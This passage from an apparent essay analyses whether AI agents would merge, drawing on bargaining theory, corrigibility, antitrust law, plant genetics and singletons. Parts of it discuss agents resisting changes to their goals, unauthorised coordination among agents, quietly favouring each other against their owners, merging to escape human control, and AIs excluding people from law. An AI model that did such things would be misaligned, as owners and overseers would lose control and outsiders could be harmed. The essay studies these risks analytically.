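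Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that successfully aligning AI systems is not enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them. Two agents that each do exactly what their owners want may still misjudge each other or demand too much. If they fail to agree on a merger, the harm will often be small, because they can go on trading.

Some goals are also hard to combine. One agent may want to publish an archive that the other wants to keep secret forever, with no obvious halfway point. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues cause many wars by themselves, because the parties can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

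Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible issues are commitment problems. A lottery can divide almost anything if the loser accepts the result, but a loser strong enough to fight may not. A joint successor could avoid this problem by drawing lots after it had received both agents' resources, when the loser could no longer back out. The agents would then fail to agree only if one of them refused to accept any chance of the outcome it opposed. Indivisible goals therefore look like a smaller obstacle for agents that can build a trustworthy successor than for states.

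### Promises to a party that cannot leave

If the two agents settle on 62.5 and 37.5 and the first then takes control of everything, only the first agent's promise protects the second agent's share. The second can no longer leave, withhold its work or sell to anyone else, so the first could cut that share to nothing.

An absorbed agent would have no means of punishing a broken promise, so it could not rely on the threat of lost business that keeps many trading partners honest. Fearon describes two gunslingers in much the same position. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Neither can rely on the threat of later revenge, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead.

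The stronger agent could try to pay the second agent in advance. Fearon studies a similar case, in which a state that is about to become more powerful can make concessions now but cannot commit itself to restraint later. Even conceding everything now may not be enough. Suppose the second agent earns 45 a year under a contract, and the stronger agent offers it all of the merged unit's first-year income of 110. If the second agent expects to get nothing after that, it would expect to be worse off by the end of the third year, when the contract would have paid it 135 in total.

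A partner that could borrow might offer a larger sum, but the second agent would have to keep the money out of the partner's reach. It could not do that if it handed over everything, including its accounts, whereas people who sell a company leave with the cash and courts protect it.

The weaker party may therefore refuse terms that look generous. In 1939 Finland would not cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have contributed to a war both sides wanted to avoid.

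According to Fearon, concessions cause this kind of war only when even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the balance of power. If the parties can trade territory in small pieces, they can keep adjusting the terms. Two merging agents could likewise hand over customers or computing power gradually. But a careful agent would worry most about things that are transferred all at once, such as the right to veto a decision or the last copy of an agent's weights.

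The weaker party can also keep some power after joining. Bavaria did this in the German Empire, whose constitution said that Bavaria's special rights could not be changed without its consent. Those rights lasted almost fifty years, until Germany lost the First World War, went through a revolution, and abolished them in the constitution of 1919.

### Whether a joint successor would keep the bargain

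An agent that absorbs another can profit by breaking the promises it made to it. If the two create a joint successor instead, neither controls the other afterwards, and the claim of the agent that would have been absorbed becomes part of the successor's goal. If both agents could verify the design, and the goal then stayed fixed, nobody would have both the power and the motive to cheat. This is an advantage over absorption, and perhaps the best reason to expect agents to accept mergers that states would refuse.

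The successor might even defend the bargain, because an agent that uses its current goal to judge a proposed change to that goal will usually find that the change makes things worse. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe this as a default incentive for rational agents to resist attempts to modify their preferences. AI safety researchers generally regard this resistance as a danger, but here it would protect the weaker partner's share.

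But a fixed goal has the same weakness as a contract, because its designers cannot foresee everything. Suppose the agents agree that the second goal will get 37.5 percent of the successor's computing power, and electricity later becomes the scarce resource. The successor must decide what the agreement implies for electricity, and neither founder is still there to object. It could follow the agreement's wording while one side loses most of the benefit.

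The founders may therefore want someone to be able to change the successor later, and whoever has that power has residual control. If one founder's developer can retrain the successor, the terms last only as long as that developer likes them. If every change needs the consent of both former owners, neither can rewrite the deal alone, but each can block a useful update until the other gives it a bigger share. That would bring back the hold-up problem the merger was supposed to remove.

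In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes an AI that would let people change its goals. It would aim for the highest expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions, rather than maximise only its current one. A joint successor built this way should be easier to correct if the founders had made a mistake. But it would seem to protect the weaker founder less, because it would also give weight to a later goal that left out that founder's claim.

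### Owners and regulators

Most AI agents today work for people or companies, who own the resources that a merger would combine, so these owners must expect to gain too. Suppose a merger between two owners' agents would earn 10 a year more than the best contract, or 5 for each owner. Each would lose the right to give its agent new tasks or switch it off, which the owner values at 8 a year. Both owners would rightly refuse, even if an agent that considered only the extra income would choose to merge.

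Agents that merged anyway would be escaping their owners' control. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had no permission to work together, so owners cannot assume their agents will stay apart when told to. Agents could also get some of the benefits of a merger without merging, for example by quietly giving each other better terms than their owners would approve.

Owners can also merge agents that would have preferred to stay separate. A company that buys another gets its AI systems and can retrain or delete them. An agent's outside option then doesn't affect the deal, unless the agent has legal rights or some way to resist. For present systems, the fifth premise therefore mostly concerns whether the owners can agree.

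Governments may stop a merger that everyone involved wants. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A firm that buys its supplier usually meets less opposition than one that buys a rival, but not always. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, which supplies processor designs to Nvidia and many of its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it two months later. A supplier that is hard to replace can be more attractive to buy, but regulators also have more reason to object, because the buyer's rivals may depend on it too.

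Competition law can also give firms a reason to merge. Competitors that agree on their prices usually break the law, but a single company is allowed to set the prices of everything it sells. If courts punished competitors whose agents coordinated too closely, some of the agents' owners might try to merge instead.

A joint successor would probably not be exempt from merger control just because nobody had bought shares. European Union rules cover lasting changes of control over a business, whether by purchase, contract or any other means. Regulators would find it harder to notice agents that stayed with separate companies while pursuing a single goal.

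### AIs that people can still correct

Many owners will want their AI to be corrigible, but Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, thought corrigibility might prevent some mergers. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible AI to preserve people's control over any new system it creates, so it could merge only into a successor that its people could still correct. A partner that accepts no human control would not want to hand its resources to a successor that those people could shut down or rewrite. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible AIs would then lose ground to AIs that are free to merge with each other.

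Dai says that corrigibility would "seemingly" make merging impossible. One reply is that corrigibility does not itself rule out a merger, because it leaves the decision to people, who could approve a successor they had less control over. Doing so would give up some of the safety that corrigibility was meant to provide.

Another reply is that the partner might accept the risk of human interference if it stands to gain enough from the merger. Suppose it would get 45 from the successor if people left the successor alone, and nothing if they rewrote it. If the partner could otherwise earn only 20 alone, it should merge as long as it thinks the chance of a rewrite is below about 56 percent. If it could earn 40 under a contract, it should refuse if it thinks the chance is above about 11 percent. Human control makes a merger less attractive but not impossible, and it matters most when the agents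 have a good contract to fall back on.

The founders could also design the successor so that a shutdown returned each side's resources. The partner would then lose much less if people shut the successor down. But a unit that either side can dissolve is closer to an alliance than to a merger, and it might lose some of the advantage of merging.

Two corrigible AIs can also have trouble merging, because they may answer to different groups of people. A natural rule would let either group shut the successor down but require both to approve any change to its goal. Either group could then demand more from the other by threatening a shutdown. This looks like an ordinary dispute between business partners, and shareholder agreements and courts already handle many of those, though not always well.

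How far a corrigible AI would fall behind depends on how much better merging is than the best contract. Suppose AIs outside human control start with 1 percent of all resources, and their resources grow by 10 percent a year because they merge. If corrigible AIs use contracts and their resources grow by 9 percent a year, the others will have about 1.6 percent of the total after fifty years. If corrigible AIs' resources grow by 5 percent a year, the others will have about 9 percent. As long as people began with most of the resources, a modest handicap would take a long time to matter, and people could use that time to restrict AIs that escape control.

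This comparison leaves out the possibility that human control also weakens contracts. Others have little reason to rely on a corrigible AI's promise if its owner can order it to break that promise. The owner can fix this by signing the contract, so that a court can hold the owner to it. In places with reliable courts, a corrigible AI might even be the more trusted partner, because an AI that no one controls may have no owner to sue.

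The argument seems stronger when applied to developers. A developer that loosened its control slightly, so that its AI could merge with more partners, might gain customers from its competitors. The competitors would then face pressure to do the same, even if they all preferred to keep full control. A rule against merging with AIs that people cannot correct would remove much of this temptation, but only if it covered so many developers that other developers' AIs had few partners left.

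## Whether consolidation ends conflict

A merger of AI agents could end the conflict between them as separate parties, but move some of it inside the new unit and leave outsiders worse off. The union of England and Scotland in 1707 had similar effects. The two countries no longer had separate armies to fight each other with, but some Scots rose against the new state in 1715 and 1745, partly because they wanted a different king. People overseas faced a stronger Britain, which went on to conquer an empire with the help of many Scots.

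### What the parties stop fighting over

Separate agents can waste a great deal just by bargaining. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts show how much with a simple game in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). Two parties each name how much of a dollar they want. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything. When there is no obvious way to split the dollar, theory cannot predict the result. Both might demand the whole dollar and get nothing, and neither could do better by changing only its own demand.

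Merging ends this contest because a single unit holds the dollar, but it can start the same contest elsewhere. With one buyer and two competing suppliers, almost every stable outcome of the game is efficient, and the buyer keeps the whole gain because the suppliers undercut each other. If the suppliers merge, the buyer faces only one supplier, and the talks can again end without a deal.

### Plants that stop making pollen

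Mitochondria have long been parts of their hosts, yet in many flowering plants their genes still work against the host's. Most of these plants produce both seeds and pollen. Mitochondria usually reach the next generation only through the seeds (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*), whereas genes in the nucleus travel through both. A mitochondrial gene can therefore spread by stopping the plant from making pollen, a condition biologists call cytoplasmic male sterility.

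Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds, and its pollen fertilises another 100 on other plants. All 100 of its own seeds inherit its mitochondria. A given copy of a nuclear gene passes to half of each group of seeds, so it also leaves 100 copies. A mitochondrial mutation then stops the plant from making pollen, and the plant puts the saved resources into 20 more seeds. The mitochondrial genes now leave 120 copies and the nuclear gene only 60. The nuclear gene would leave more copies than before only if the plant more than doubled its seeds.

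A nuclear mutation that restores the pollen can therefore spread too. *Chicken or egg?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these restorer genes make proteins that attach to RNA, and that they can suppress the sterility gene at several stages. Rice has several sterility genes with different restorers, which suggests that new sterility genes arose repeatedly and restorers evolved to suppress them. But the paper also describes restorers that probably had other functions before the sterility genes appeared. In maize, plants without a working copy of one restorer develop abnormally even when they have no sterility gene.

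The conflict doesn't have to end with one side winning. While plants without pollen are rare, they can rely on their neighbours' pollen and put more resources into seeds. As they become common, each remaining pollen producer fathers more of the next generation, so restorer genes spread. Sometimes the sterility gene and the restorer both spread to every plant. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that all the plants then make pollen, and the conflict shows up only when somebody crosses them with plants that lack the restorer. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* describes such a hidden system in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that geneticists often study.

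Clear cases of conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes over sex allocation are rare in animals. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* found no strong sign of it in a flatworm that is both male and female. Ågren and Clark expect less conflict in plants that mostly fertilise themselves, because a mitochondrial gene that stopped such a plant's pollen would prevent the seeds the gene needs to survive.

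Even a thorough merger can therefore leave conflict between the parts if they succeed in different ways. Suppose the warehouse and forecasting agents merge, and the new unit makes more copies of the forecasting modules that other modules consult most. After many rounds of copying, it may end up with forecasters that give vague answers, because a vague answer leads to a second question. Copying modules according to the whole unit's profit would avoid this, but each module's contribution to profit is harder to measure than how often it is consulted.

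### Lobbying the head office

Divisions of a company compete for money and staff, and the head of the company decides who gets them. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. These losses include the effort people spend swaying decisions for their own benefit, the bad decisions that follow, and whatever the organisation gives up to limit the lobbying.

Oliver Williamson asked why a firm cannot buy its supplier, leave it alone and step in only when that helps. Grossman and Hart answered with their theory of ownership, and influence costs offer another answer. An owner with the authority to make good interventions can also make bad ones, and divisions will lobby for a bad intervention because it may be very profitable for one of them. Milgrom and Roberts think this problem also affects consultancies and software companies, which have few of the physical assets on which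 Grossman and Hart's theory depends. If so, it could affect merged AI agents even if they own few physical assets.

Suppose a company head can give a budget of 40 to one of two divisions. If each division's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort, each does best to spend 10 when the other spends 10. Together they spend 20, half the budget. If choosing the better division is worth only 15 more than splitting the money by a fixed rule, the company should adopt the rule, even though it will sometimes fund the wrong division.

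AI divisions might produce persuasive reports with almost no effort. The head would then lose less through wasted effort but perhaps more through bad decisions.

Companies sometimes deal with influence costs by undoing a merger. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) argues that the prospect of decline and layoffs leads to extra lobbying within a company that has several units. This helps explain why companies sell units that perform poorly, often to a firm already in a related business.

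Giving the centre less authority can also help. *When does coordination require centralization* (Alonso and colleagues, 2008) models a firm in which a greater need to coordinate improves communication between divisions but worsens communication between each division and headquarters. Leaving decisions to the divisions can then work better, even when coordination is extremely important.

### Unions that break apart

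Conflict can also arise in a political union when a member wants to leave. According to PIC Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, most armed conflicts since the end of the Cold War have been about self-determination. The Global Observatory (2014) counts 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011, and Griffiths (2016), in *The State of Secession in International Politics*, counts 55 active in 2011.

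*Secession and political violence*, however, describes most secessionist activity as non-violent and separatist violence as statistically quite rare. Separatist movements can still account for most wars. If 10 of 50 movements were at war in a world with 18 wars, only a fifth of the movements would be violent, but they would account for more than half of the wars.

*Does violent secessionism work?* (Griffiths and Wasser, 2019) finds no evidence that violence helps a movement gain independence. No movement trying to leave a contiguous state, as opposed to an overseas empire, succeeded without at least some use of institutional methods. An agreed way to leave may therefore prevent some wars. The evidence is only suggestive, because governments that allow a legal route to independence may also be the least willing to fight.

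Many of the new states since 1945 left empires that had absorbed them by force, so absorption can fail long after the absorbed party seemed to have lost control of its own affairs. These cases are weaker evidence about unions that both sides chose, although Deutsch and his colleagues also found that separate states kept the peace with each other more easily than states under a common government did.

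### One goal or a union of goals

Lobbying and secession both depend on parts that gain or lose separately. A joint successor that maximised one explicit goal would have no divisions with their own budgets to defend. If it moved computing power from one task to another, no part would count that as a loss or have a reason to leave.

Even so, the conflict seen in plants could return. A successor with a clear goal might train thousands of helpers for particular tasks and keep those with the best scores. Some helpers could pursue the scores at the expense of the goal, and the successor would then have to police them as the nucleus polices mitochondria.

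Copies with exactly the same goal can also disagree about facts. Two copies in different data centres might each receive evidence that somebody had tampered with the other. Each would then have reason to shut the other down to protect their common goal. Secure communication, rather than a shared goal, would make such a dispute less likely.

In a loose union, where each agent keeps its own goal, all the conflicts found in companies and federations can persist. Members would lobby over anything they owned in common, and a member might want to leave once it found better partners. A member that could take its share when it left would be harder for the others to exploit, but it could also demand more by threatening to leave. Since nobody can yet write down what a language model pursues, early mergers would probably be closer to loose unions than to agents with one explicit goal.

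### Whether law would protect people outside

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people can live safely alongside much more capable AIs if both use the same law. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares this to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, and mostly needs neighbours who respect property rights, much more than neighbours who share the retiree's values. Hanson expects that people could live well on what they own if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people.

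*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds that such robots would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. Powerful people obey the law because they fear the consequences of breaking it. An AI that robbed a retiree would also risk weakening rules that protected it from other AIs.

Wei Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile, because AIs that could merge would not need laws among themselves.

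Dai's objection can matter well before all AIs have merged. Suppose an AI could take property worth 10 from people, but every other AI would then stop dealing with it. If it has nine partners and each relation is worth 2, it would lose 18, so it does better to leave people alone. If mergers among the others leave it with three partners, and each relation is still worth 2, it would lose only 6. But if each relation with these larger partners is worth 6, it would still lose 18. Law restrains AIs less when they move their dealings inside one unit, and a fall in the number of AIs does not by itself weaken it.

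Hanson's argument also requires the AIs to treat theft from people as a breach of their own law, which they might not do. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa that gave Africans little protection. The powers remained rivals and later went to war with one another, so they were able to exclude others from an agreement without merging.

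Even laws that cover people need enough support from the powerful. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains that law can protect the weak as long as a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. If 100 equally powerful AIs upheld a law, 51 would have to turn against it to overturn it, but if they had merged into three equal blocs, two blocs would be enough.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AIs to exclude people even without merging. *Why not wait on AI risk* quotes his claim that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, partly because people could not reason reliably about the AIs' code. It also quotes Hanson, who finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system. Even if Hanson is right, people may not be safe, because the AIs in Yudkowsky's claim only need to cooperate.

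A 2024 lecture at Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, gives another reason for doubt. Law is useful to people partly because they have limited memories, are prone to favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. An AI without these limits has less reason to value law, whether or not it can merge.

Hanson's advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values* addresses some of these worries. He wants people and robots to live among each other, so that many natural alliances include both, and to use the same or similar institutions. If AIs held property jointly with people and relied on the same courts, they could not easily drop the rules that protect people without disrupting their own affairs. Mergers among AIs would weaken this protection if they replaced those mixed alliances.

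Shared values could protect people where law failed. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. A merger could preserve such a goal if one founder had it, but the example with linear utilities showed that a successor can give a goal a weight of 0.4 and still devote no resources to it.

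### What a merged bloc needs from outsiders

A merged bloc can still gain from trade, since it will rarely be best at everything, but it may need each outside partner less. Suppose a repair firm's only customers are the warehouse agent and the forecasting agent. The warehouse agent would lose 30 without the firm, and the firm would lose 20 without the warehouse agent. After the two agents merge, the whole unit can use the forecaster's own repair skills and would lose only 5 if the firm left. The firm would lose 40, because its two customers have become one, so the unit can now demand much better terms.

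Some outsiders would become more important, because a growing bloc might need more land, minerals or electricity, and the owners could charge more for them. But a bloc can seize a mine if law no longer restrains it, whereas it needs a person's cooperation to get skilled work. Being able to withhold work therefore protects an outsider more than owning something valuable does, though this protection will weaken as AIs learn to do the work themselves.

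Large units also help to write the rules that outsiders live under. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021) compared mergers in the United States with political spending from 1999 to 2017. Mergers were associated with more lobbying, by both individual firms and trade associations, and with the creation of in-house lobbying teams. The correlation doesn't prove that merging caused the extra lobbying, but it plausibly could, because a larger firm gains more from a favourable rule. If a rule is worth 100 to an industry, a firm with a tenth of the market gains about 10 from it. After merging with a rival of the same size, it gains about 20 and has reason to spend more on getting the rule passed.

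### One bloc or several

If pairs of agents merge, and the merged units then merge with each other, the result could be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic that left its members free to pursue very different goals. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so a singleton could form without any merger.

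Whether mergers would go that far depends partly on how much waste each further merger prevents. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 16 equal blocs merge in pairs until one is left, and each round of mergers uses up 10 units of resources in total. It compares two assumptions about the friction between blocs. In the first, every pair of blocs wastes 1 unit, whatever their size. In the second, a pair's waste grows with the product of their sizes, as it might in an arms race where larger rivals have more to fight over.

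| Round of mergers | Saved if every pair wastes the same | Saved if waste grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 blocs to 8 | 92 | 8 |
| 8 blocs to 4 | 22 | 16 |
| 4 blocs to 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 2 blocs to 1 | 1 | 64 |

If every pair of blocs wastes the same amount, merging stops at four blocs, because the next round would save 5 and cost 10. If waste grows with the size of the blocs, the first round costs more than it saves, so merging may never start, even though merging all the way would save 120 and cost 40. If something else had already reduced the blocs to eight, every later round would save more than it cost. Diminishing gains are therefore a reason to expect several blocs only if friction comes mostly from the number of relationships. They would also do less to slow merging if AI passed the coordination threshold, because larger units would then keep becoming more productive.

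The units left out may resist. If two of three equal blocs merge, the third faces a rival twice its size. Suppose the pair would gain 10 from merging and the third would lose 15. If the third could trust the others to keep an agreement, it could give them 12 to stay apart, and all three would be better off than under the merger. If it couldn't trust them, it might attack before the merger was complete, or hurry to join one of them first. Fear of exclusion can speed up consolidation as well as prevent it. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force against powerful opponents could be costly and risky, and that trying to prevent one could be too.

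Distance is another obstacle. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A unit spread over several stars could not consult all its parts before responding to an emergency. Copies with the same explicit goal might still act as one unit, but a loose union would struggle to settle disputes at that range, and its members could diverge. Bostrom notes that several singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect each other.

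He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because of the long trend from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. More recently, however, states have tended to fragment. Griffiths counts 131 states founded since 1945, and his article argues that the problem for modern states is how to hold together rather than how to expand. International organisations have also grown since then, so the record supports no simple forecast. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to maintain, while cryptography could make strong central control harder.

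### What independent units are worth

According to Bostrom, the main benefit of a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could also prevent a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared, and stop competition from favouring ways of life that nobody wants.

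The case for merging to end an arms race depends on what a treaty could achieve instead. If two blocs each spend 30 units of resources on weapons aimed only at each other, merging would free 60. A treaty with good inspections might free 50 while leaving both blocs independent, so merging would add only 10. If neither bloc can verify what the other is building, a merger may be the only way to free any of the 60 or to avoid war. But the blocs would then also have trouble verifying the design of a joint successor.

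But Bostrom observes that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state adopts ruinous policies today, other states may overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to a country that does better. None of this would help under a bad singleton. A good one might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger, although it could presumably reverse that policy later.

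Variety also matters for discovery. Milgrom and Roberts cite historians who say much of Western innovation happened because many separate people could decide to try something and bear the gains or losses. They accept that this history doesn't prove a modern planner couldn't do as well. A singleton could run many experiments, but it would judge them all itself and might never fund an idea that its way of thinking led it to dismiss.

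Independent units can check each other's mistakes. If five units each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a question, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But five companies that use copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, so they could lose much of this protection even without merging. Using different kinds of AI may matter as much as having different owners.

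The calculation reverses if any single unit can cause a catastrophe. If each of five independent units has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single unit. More independent units therefore help when others can correct a mistake in time, but add to the danger when one mistake is irreversible.

Separate units can usually merge later, but a singleton might be impossible to undo. Bostrom thinks one could remain stable forever if its security technology prevented challenges from within. Suppose a merger has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing 60. It loses 4 on average, so the parties should refuse. If they could wait until tests showed whether the merger would turn out well, and merge only if it would, they would gain 8 on average. Waiting is then better than merging at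 once, unless the risk of war in the meantime outweighs the advantage.
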